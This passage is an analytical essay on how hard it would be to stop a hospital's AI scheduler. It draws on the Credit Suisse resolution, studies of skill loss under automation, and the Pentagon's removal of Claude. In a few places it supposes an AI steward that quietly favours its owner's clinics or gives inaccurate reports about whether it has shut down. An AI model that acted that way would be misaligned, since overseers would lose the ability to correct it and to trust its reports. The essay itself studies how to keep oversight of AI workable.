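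Resolution powers mainly lower T. The authorities can replace a bank's managers, transfer its business to a temporary "bridge bank" and briefly stop trading partners from cancelling contracts, without asking shareholders or creditors. Ordinary bankruptcy can take years, which is too slow for a bank because it can lose its customers in days.

Living wills also lower T. These are plans for how a bank would recover from a crisis or how the authorities would break it up, and they are written and updated while the bank is healthy. They show which companies in the group do essential work and what information officials would need on the first day.

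Loss-absorbing debt consists of bonds that the authorities may cancel or turn into shares if the bank fails, which is called a bail-in. A bail-in puts the losses on investors who accepted the risk in return for interest, though the total loss is no smaller. It leaves the bank with enough capital to carry on, so F is higher. But it can also do harm, because investors who lose money this way may sell similar bonds in other banks.

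Separating critical functions raises F for the public that needs them. Switzerland's two largest banks each moved their domestic deposits, short-term loans and payments into a Swiss company with its own banking licence. In principle, each company could keep paying wages and honouring bank cards while the rest of its group went bankrupt.

All four reforms make it easier to remove a bank's owners without stopping its services. If the company behind a hospital network's AI misbehaved, the network could likewise move the AI to a new operator. This would help little if the AI itself were at fault.

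### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Credit Suisse was Switzerland's second-largest bank and had been through years of scandals. Customers withdrew 138 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of 2022. A second run began in March 2023, just after several American banks had failed. The regulator, FINMA, said on 15 March that Credit Suisse still met its capital and liquidity requirements, but four days later the bank was about to run out of money.

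FINMA had prepared to restructure Credit Suisse. According to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023), the bank had earned full marks for its resolution planning only months earlier. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* records that the restructuring orders were ready to sign on Sunday 19 March. They would have wiped out the shareholders, replaced the chair and added about 73 billion francs of capital by cancelling some bonds and converting others into shares. The bank would have reopened on Monday with top-quality capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, more than three times the usual Swiss requirement.

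The government instead arranged for UBS, the country's largest bank, to take over Credit Suisse. UBS gave Credit Suisse's shareholders 3 billion francs in UBS shares. The state promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered the two banks up to 250 billion in loans. An emergency decree allowed the deal to go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders. The need for a shareholder vote had stopped Barclays in 2008.

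The authorities had considered four courses of action, all of which needed emergency lending:

| Option | What would happen | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by UBS | Credit Suisse joins a stronger rival | Public guarantees, and only one giant Swiss bank left |
| Restructuring | Investors bear the losses and the bank reopens | Customers might keep leaving; nobody had tried it on this scale |
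| State ownership | The state becomes the only shareholder | Taxpayers take on all the bank's risks |
| Bankruptcy of the group | The separate Swiss company carries on | Severe market shock, and the Swiss company might not survive |

The *Federal Council report on banking stability* (2024) gives the Swiss government's main reason for rejecting the restructuring. Customers had fled because they no longer trusted the bank, and extra capital might not have brought them back. The new strategy would have been much the same as the one Credit Suisse had announced in 2022, and the same executives would have been carrying it out on Monday morning.

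FINMA also points out that if the takeover failed, the loss-absorbing bonds would still be available, but if the restructuring failed, only bankruptcy would be left. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) reports that the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, was unwilling to let Switzerland experiment as the first country to close a global bank. Thomas Jordan, the head of the central bank, said that resolution would be "anything but helpful" in such fragile markets.

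Others thought the restructuring could have worked. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) found no material obstacle left and reported that the foreign authorities involved were ready to support it. Representatives of 13 large investors told the FSB that markets had expected a resolution. The FSB concluded that its framework was sound because it had given the Swiss a workable alternative, though it wanted better public lending arrangements, a wider choice of tools and more work on American securities law. The FSB was judging its own standard, in consultation with the authorities that had handled the crisis. But the Swiss finance ministry also commissioned a report, the Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), and most of the people interviewed for it thought the risks were surmountable, although the group considered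 a more pessimistic view defensible.

A Swiss parliamentary inquiry credited the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis. It also found that the too-big-to-fail rules could not withstand a crisis of confidence (Swiss Parliament, 2024).

FINMA says it would have ordered the restructuring that same Sunday if the takeover talks had failed. If so, the power to close Credit Suisse was usable as a last resort, and officials didn't use it because they preferred the takeover. The restructuring plan may also have helped officials bargain, since UBS could have demanded more from a government with no alternative. The separation of the Swiss company looks less successful. It had its own licence and accounts but shared the group's name, and the Swiss Federal Council doubted that it could regain the markets' confidence after the rest of the group had collapsed.

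The takeover also removed the best fallback, because no other Swiss bank is large enough to buy UBS if it gets into trouble. A full bail-in of UBS would also be much bigger than one at Credit Suisse would have been. The Expert Group on Banking Stability put UBS's loss-absorbing bonds at about 100 billion francs, compared with 57 billion at Credit Suisse.

### Did lenders come to believe in closure?

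*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) estimates how likely investors thought the American government was to rescue a giant bank. Its model uses the accounts of six such banks and the market prices of their debt, shares and share options. Share and option prices reflect the risk of insolvency, which usually ruins shareholders even if the government steps in. Debt prices reflect both that risk and whether investors expect the government to repay lenders. If a bank is at serious risk of insolvency and can still borrow cheaply, its lenders probably expect a rescue.

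According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), the estimated chance that the government would rescue an insolvent giant bank was about 95% before the crisis, fell to around 90% afterwards, and eventually fell to as low as 80%. The average was still about 87%.

Even so, this was a large change for lenders. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of becoming insolvent within a year, and lenders would then lose half their money without a rescue. If they think a rescue is 95% likely, they expect to lose 0.05% of what they lend. At 87%, they expect to lose 0.13%, more than two and a half times as much. Berndt and colleagues found that, at a given risk of insolvency, the banks' large-scale borrowing cost roughly 170% more after the crisis.

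The direction of this change is more certain than the probabilities themselves. In 2020 Duffie reported from an earlier draft of the same research that the chance of a rescue had fallen from 65% to about 20%, which would mean that lenders had come to expect closure. Probabilities of bad events inferred from prices are also higher than ordinary forecasts, because investors pay extra for protection against losses in a crisis.

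*Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads* (Falasconi, 2026) considers another explanation, that lenders charged more because the banks had become weaker. It compares the price of insurance against a bank's default with the chance of default implied by share options. After 2010 that chance returned to its pre-crisis level while the insurance stayed expensive, which suggests that lenders expected to lose more if a bank defaulted. In Falasconi's model, borrowing costs rose by 0.34 percentage points. Declining faith in rescues added 0.28 points, weaker banks added 0.18, and stricter capital rules subtracted 0.12. The banks also borrowed less relative to their assets, and about half of that reduction came from the lower chance of a rescue.

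Under the same model, the estimated chance of a rescue fell from about 94% before 2008 to 75% after the United States passed its resolution law in 2010. It stayed there through 2013, then slowly rose to about 85%. This may be because investors' memory of Lehman faded while nobody used the new powers on a giant bank. If so, disuse was slowly weakening the threat of closure, but the estimates don't establish the cause.

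The rescue of Credit Suisse is compatible with closure having become more credible in America. Even investors who thought closure had become much more likely still expected a rescue most of the time. A single rescue is only about 1.09 times as likely when its true chance is 95% as when it is 87%, so it is very weak evidence about which figure is right. Credit Suisse's shareholders still lost most of their investment, and bonds with a face value of about 16 billion francs became worthless. But holders of the other 57 billion francs of loss-absorbing bonds were not bailed in, which should have made lenders to other European banks less afraid of a bail-in. The published American estimates end in 2023 and are little help in judging whether it did.

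### What a steward's overseers would lack

UBS could take over Credit Suisse because it already did the same kind of work with its own staff and systems. A hospital network could turn to a rival scheduler if one had the capacity and did not share the first one's faults. But a rival that absorbs a failed steward then becomes harder to replace, as UBS did, so one spare supplier may be enough for only one failure. The authorities would be wise to move the hospitals to several suppliers, even if a single supplier could take them all sooner.

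FINMA, the central bank and foreign regulators all employed people who understood banking and could do their jobs without Credit Suisse. FINMA did rely on Credit Suisse's own systems to value the bank's assets quickly, but the authorities could judge the results and prepare a restructuring without leaving the decision to the bank. By contrast, a board whose staff had forgotten how to schedule an operating theatre would have to ask the steward what would happen if it were switched off.

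Central banks also have an unusual advantage in a crisis, because they can create money. Switzerland made up to 250 billion francs of credit available in a few days. But no institution can produce several hundred experienced schedulers over a weekend, so any rule requiring a fallback for AI would have to ensure that these people were already in place.

But the officials who had to use the Swiss plan were not convinced by it, partly because they doubted that customers would trust the reopened bank. Patients and staff could likewise distrust a hospital's fallback if they had never seen it work. The FDIC's many small closures suggest that practising on a ward or a single hospital, where a mistake would do limited harm, could help.

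Credit Suisse would have run out of money on Monday, so the authorities had to decide by Sunday night. If a steward gradually turned against people's interests, the board would face no such deadline and could keep putting off its decision.

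## Experiments and field studies on skills lost when machines do the work

A hospital board that wants to stop its AI scheduler needs people who can still do the scheduling. Engineers faced a similar problem decades ago in chemical plants and aircraft, where a computer did the routine work and a human operator stood by to take over. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest, including emergencies, to the operator. Automating the routine work also takes away the practice it gave the operator.

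An experienced operator can move a chemical process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. Bainbridge argued that after years of only watching, the same operator may overshoot and make the process oscillate, and may then be unable to tell whether the original fault or their own clumsiness is the cause. The operator will also be taking over because something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

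People can lose a skill they once had, or never acquire it. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. People can also stop noticing that they need to step in. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

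When people lose a skill or never learn it, shutting down the steward does them more harm. When they fail to notice trouble, they underestimate the danger from the steward.

Supervising a machine is hard even for someone who stays alert. If managers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, its supervisor can't check each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. A good controller also compensates for a growing fault, which hides the fault until the controller can no longer do so. A scheduling AI might make up for a slow loss of nurses by tightening the rotas every month, and the wards would seem fine until the rotas couldn't be tightened any further.

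Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to stop. An aircraft in flight can't be shut down this way, and a busy hospital is more like the aircraft. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in human training, because people rarely have to intervene. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, describes a similar difficulty in armed forces, where soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real.

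Bainbridge was arguing from other people's studies and from plants she knew. She did not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 US airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and graded how well the pilots performed.

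The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During the arrival, with the autopilot off and no display showing them how to move the controls, they strayed from only 1 of 48 assigned courses. They missed 15% of their assigned speeds, compared with 8% on autopilot, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Only 2 of them said they practised flying this way even sometimes.

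Casner and colleagues made 16 pilots navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, which normally keeps track of where the plane is and what comes next. The pilots struggled to keep track of this themselves. All of them had learned the method in training, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune in a beacon and fly to it. But 7 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing if they could not see the runway, 3 descended below the minimum safe height on the chart, and 6 failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

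About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer was on, compared with 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following along while the computer navigated, and so had lost the habit of navigating themselves. But the study had only 16 pilots, and the weaker navigators may simply have been more prone to daydreaming.

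Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the study shows a weakness but not how far they had declined. Casner and colleagues rely on a 1971 experiment in which newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculations got significantly worse. American rules reflect this difference. After six months without flying, a pilot may no longer fly on instruments, but even after almost two years may still fly without passengers under the rules for good visibility.

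Hospital scheduling is almost entirely the kind of work that the pilots did badly. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, so they were out of practice at parts of a job they still did every week, while a scheduler who retired when the AI arrived would have had no practice since.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using an AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres used it on some dates and not others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after the AI arrived.

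In the three months before AI was introduced, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in 648 colonoscopies done without the AI. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The fall in detection may have had other causes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra work might have caused the fall. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if their earlier results had been partly luck. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas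 per examination as before.

The change also seems too quick to be explained by forgetting. These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and in the later period they still did nearly half their examinations without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such a tool become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors had picked up a bad habit, which would probably be easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

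When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was better than they did without it in the same months but no better than before it arrived. The AI may have made up for only part of a real loss of skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. If Budzyń and colleagues are right about the loss of skill, the centres had come to depend on the AI without gaining anything from it, and switching it off would have lowered their detection rate by 2.9 percentage points.

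A newer trial in Norway found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
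|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. The less experienced group's average in the last column is still higher than at the start, but the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 examinations between them in the final phase, which pushed up the average.

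This is good news, but it does not rule out a fairly large loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The study also had no comparison group, and everyone went through the phases in the same order, so the less experienced doctors' growing experience could have hidden some deskilling.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Claims that AI is already making doctors worse at their jobs therefore rely on data from a few months at four clinics.

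### People who learn with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who gets the AI. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version designed to give hints, written with teachers' help, rather than answers, and some with only their books and notes.

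The ordinary chatbot raised marks on the practice problems by 48%, and the version with hints raised them by 127%. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only books, while those who had used the version with hints did about as well as the books-only group. The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned any less.

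In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, mostly in junior jobs, to complete two short tasks using a software library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the rest. Those with the assistant had finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, but they chose to use it that way, so they may already have been keener to learn.

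A study from Poland found a result in the other direction. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six new doctors, three of whom had learned colonoscopy with an AI that marks polyps. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. Although the study covered 6,000 patients, it had only three doctors in each group and did not assign them at random, so one unusually careful trainee could account for much of the difference.

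Still, it is plausible that this kind of AI teaches trainees, because it draws a box around a suspicious spot and then leaves them to look and decide, as a good colleague might. The chatbot that gave hints also left pupils to do the work, whereas the ordinary one would do it for them. Bainbridge thought that operators come to understand a process only by using their knowledge and seeing whether it works. A new hospital manager who receives a finished rota from the AI every morning gets the answer without doing either.

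The tests of pupils and programmers came soon after short periods of practice, so they can't show the effects of a whole career with AI. People might catch up later, or they might never need to learn the skill. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, contrast narrow deskilling, such as getting slower at mental arithmetic because of calculators, with a broad decline in abilities such as critical reasoning and judgement. They suggest the narrow kind arguably matters less, partly because calculators are so reliable.

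That argument is weaker for an AI steward. If the hospital's scheduler were as reliable as a calculator, losing the old skill would not harm patients in an ordinary year. But the board might want to stop the scheduler for another reason, such as misconduct by the company that owns it, and the hospital would then need the skill.

### Noticing that something is wrong

None of the colonoscopy studies tested whether people notice when the machine itself goes wrong, because spotting an adenoma means noticing a problem in the patient. The table sorts the experiments by the losses Bainbridge described.

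| Study | Losing a skill once held | Never acquiring it | Failing to notice trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | Indirectly, with no earlier test | Not tested | Partly, through hidden instrument faults |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Fall found, cause uncertain | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pedersen and colleagues | No significant loss | No clear effect on less experienced doctors | Not tested |
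| Orzeszko and colleagues | Not tested | AI-trained doctors did better | Not tested |
| Bastani and colleagues | Not tested | Worse with the ordinary chatbot | Not tested |
| Shen and Tamkin | Not tested | Worse with the assistant | Partly, through questions on finding errors |

The experiment with pilots comes closest to testing whether people notice a failure. Casner and colleagues secretly turned off the warnings of instrument failure, then gave each pilot false altitude, heading and airspeed readings. In 47 of 48 cases the pilot remarked that something was wrong. But with the false altitude, only 11 of the 16 pilots checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 drifted from their assigned altitude. With the false airspeed, 15 let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times before they resolved the problem.

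These pilots usually noticed the fault but often failed to work out what it was. That should worry anyone who plans to rely on overrides, because a board has to know which of the AI's decisions to reverse. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap between their groups on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI's work.

The pilots were also better placed to notice trouble than a steward's overseers would be. They knew that researchers were watching them, and a false airspeed becomes apparent within minutes. If a scheduler slowly began to favour its owner's private clinics, the bias might take years to become apparent, and the staff who remembered a fairer arrangement would be leaving during that time.

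There is less evidence on whether practice brings these abilities back. Casner and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that computer-based simulators can keep this kind of skill up. Yet the pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument failures did no better than the others in any of the three tests, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and argued that training should therefore teach general strategies. Drills for a steward's overseers could have the same weakness if they always cover the same breakdown. None of these studies retrained people who had lost a skill and then tested them again.

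### What experts think about overreliance

Expert opinion is weaker evidence, but it covers a broader range of harms. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers.

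Overreliance and unsafe use came 8th when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th when those who knew about each risk rated how severe its harms would be. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have been swayed by vivid risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale missed some of what concerned them. They also say that slow social changes may be harder to picture on such a scale than an attack. The experts were judging harm up to 2030, but a society might take twenty years to become dependent on a steward.

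The category is also much broader than the subject here, since it includes emotional attachment to chatbots and bad medical advice. Some of the written comments are more relevant. One anonymous expert expected people to rely so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they would be unable to "just turn it off" and find out what was wrong. Another thought overreliance would be extremely hard to reverse once institutions had built it into their work.

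These comments show that some specialists take the problem seriously, but they are not forecasts with a track record. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than most experts.

### From skilled people to a working hospital

Experiments test people one at a time, but an organisation's ability to work without the AI also depends on how many skilled people it still has. Suppose scheduling the twelve hospitals by hand takes 60 trained people, and 12 of them still work there. If each has kept 90% of their old speed, together they can do 18% of the work. A refresher course that restored their full speed would raise this to only 20%. Hiring another 12 people and training them to the 90% standard would instead raise it from 18% to 36%.

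The share of staff who can do a job by hand can fall even if nobody forgets anything. If a tenth of the experienced staff leave each year and their replacements learn only to work with the AI, then after ten years about 35% of the staff will ever have done the job by hand. All 16 of Casner's pilots had learned to fly without the automation, and Casner and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for pilots who train differently. Their study may therefore overstate how well future pilots will fly by hand.

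There may also now be too much work for the old method. The network treats a third more patients than it did before the AI, so the former schedulers could handle only three-quarters of them, even if they all came back with their skills intact. Tests of individual skill would not detect this shortfall.

The schedulers would also need working software and a picture of what was currently happening. Bainbridge mentioned that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Schedulers taking over twelve hospitals from an AI would have to learn which patients were waiting, which theatres were free and what the AI had planned for the afternoon. If only the AI could read those records, they would have to start by walking round the wards and collecting the information by hand.

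An organisation can also cope better than its average employee. It can keep a few experts and write down what they know. In an emergency, a hospital can cancel routine operations and assign its staff to the sickest patients, a poorer fallback that still has some value. Ibrahim and colleagues list the restructuring of hospital departments around AI as a long-term danger separate from the loss of doctors' skills. The distinction makes sense because managers could reorganise a department around the AI within a year, while its doctors were still fully able to work without it.

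Rebuilding would take longer. If each of the 12 remaining schedulers could train two recruits a year while doing her own job, filling the other 48 posts would take two years, provided none of the 12 retired in the meantime.

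## What happened when AI systems in use were withdrawn

In 2026, during a war with Iran, the US Department of Defense removed Anthropic's Claude, an AI model its staff had come to rely on. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being free to use it for all lawful purposes.

### What the Pentagon had to give up

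Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's checks for classified work in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Claude turned large amounts of raw intelligence into readable summaries. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, told the magazine that the military used it more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It ran on top of other software and could not fire weapons.

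One of Claude's main uses was in the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists generative AI as one of Maven's functions, alongside detecting objects in images and managing targets. The platform could presumably keep running without Claude. But Air Force Times reported in March that Maven also contained prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

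In February, before officials acted, one of them conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government work (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

### A six-month deadline

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its work to another provider. Hegseth wrote that American troops would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech" (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). His complaint resembles what economists call the hold-up problem.

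In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A memo dated 6 March gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove the company's products. CBS News made the memo public in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Breaking Defense (2026) later obtained an almost identical memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September.

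The March memo also allowed exemptions. A unit could keep using Claude for "mission-critical activities" if it had no viable alternative and submitted a plan for reducing the risk (Reuters, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026). This is sensible for a military at war, but it exempts the uses people depend on most and gives units little reason to look for alternatives. If the hospital board put the same clause in its shutdown plan, every ward would be exempt by the tenth year.

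### Users who did not want to switch

Many Claude users thought it was better than the alternatives. One contractor told Air Force Times that Grok, xAI's model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to stall, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Others wanted to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

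People who expect an order to lapse can save effort by waiting, and if enough of them wait, the order becomes harder to carry out. Lenders to giant banks likewise didn't prepare for a closure because they expected a rescue. The Pentagon could overcome the temptation to wait because it is a hierarchy. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". A government that shut down an AI steward would have much less power over the millions of people who wanted the steward back.

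In some offices, staff went back to doing Claude's tasks by hand, such as searching large data sets with tools like Microsoft Excel. The official who described this thought the change was wasteful, but people could evidently still do the work. They had used Claude for little more than a year, so most of them had probably done the same job without it recently, whereas the hospital's schedulers had retired.

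Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, but the Pentagon also had to disconnect Claude from each system it worked with and get security approval for its replacement. In the shutdown cost, T was high mainly because of everything people had built around the model.

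Kahn also pointed out that every model makes characteristic mistakes, and that people who have used one for months learn which of its answers to check. After the changeover, they would for a while keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. A hospital that moved to a rival scheduler would have the same problem, and its first months with the rival could be more dangerous than normal use of either system.

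### How long it took

Within hours of the February order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. But on 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that even starting to move off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

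*Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, from the Russian business outlet BFM.ru, reported on 26 August that the Pentagon had removed 90% of Anthropic's products. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, gave the same figure on 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as expecting to finish by the end of the month. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that removing the last tenth was slow. In October Pentagon officials confirmed to the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

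The removal therefore took about seven months, more than a month past Hegseth's original deadline but still much faster than Saunders had estimated. The department may have hurried the certification, or Saunders may have had the slowest cases in mind. The gap is mildly encouraging for anyone deciding whether to stop a steward. Estimates of how hard it would be to remove the system will mostly come from people who work with it, and they may overestimate the difficulty if they like it.

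### When did Claude leave Maven?

Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago". That is hard to reconcile with the BBC's report, as summarised on a Taiwanese news site in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). According to this summary, several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude until early October, including for operations against Iran. The article describes Claude as deeply integrated into the military's main intelligence and data systems, where it helped to analyse images and identify possible targets, which closely matches a description of Maven.

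Both accounts could be true if Maven changed models in the summer while analysts kept using Claude in some systems that had not yet switched. Otherwise, one of them is wrong. Michael had a reason to present the removal as quick and easy, since Anthropic was challenging the ban in court. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and some may have been users who never wanted to switch.

The Pentagon had written orders, fixed deadlines and an official website where units reported their compliance, yet there are still two accounts of when a model stopped helping to choose targets. A board that ordered its AI scheduler to stop would need its own way of checking that every part of it had stopped. If the board relied on reports from the AI, or from managers who wanted to keep it, it might wrongly believe the AI had shut down.

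### Was the replacement any worse?

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on CBS that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Michael went further and told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. But Palantir sells Maven to the Pentagon, and Michael had led the failed negotiations.

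A less satisfied official, who asked not to be named, told Vincent that they could get as much done in twenty minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. Most of that gap seems to come from the government's AI portal, where the official couldn't build agents or connect the AI to an inbox, so the gap is a poor measure of the models. A comparison of errors and working times before and after the change would be better evidence than any of these opinions.

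Michael did admit that, quite apart from the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. In March, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the defence company Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from losing Claude, because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. The forecast came from a company eager to keep its largest customer happy, but it is what one would expect from a buyer with a high F. Rules that require a second supplier are meant to limit the impact of losing one in this way.

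A customer with only one supplier also has to worry that the supplier will cut off service. When a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, the majority took seriously Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in March that the company's restrictions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The case may continue, since *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reported in October that 17 former officials had backed a request for the court to reconsider. Whoever is right about the law, buying from several companies makes it easier to drop one and reduces the disruption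 if one withdraws.

### Changing supplier and doing without AI

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic as a supplier but never tried to do without AI, and it was expanding its use of other models in the same months. On 31 August, officials announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One official with access to the portal had told staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The department's overall dependence on AI was probably growing as its dependence on Anthropic ended.

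The two kinds of withdrawal can cause very different losses. In the earlier hospital example, the loss was 20 from moving to a good rival scheduler and 90 from going back to a decayed human fallback. The Pentagon's experience shows that a large organisation can absorb the loss from switching to a rival within a year, even when its users object and it is fighting a war, provided that other companies sell something similar. The only evidence about going back to human work comes from the few people who used Excel to cover a gap until a new model arrived.

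Often people need only a new supplier. If one company uses its AI to overcharge hospitals or favour its own clinics, a competitor can take over the work. People would have to do without AI, at least for a time, if every available model had the same fault or if they decided that no AI should make a certain kind of decision. A rival's product may also have the feature the buyer wanted to escape. O'Brien and Toropin report that OpenAI said it had sought protections similar to Anthropic's against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that it later had to amend its agreements with the Pentagon.

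Having several models can still leave a single point of failure. The new models in Maven still run on Palantir's platform, so having three language models to choose from would not help the Pentagon much if it wanted to stop using Palantir.

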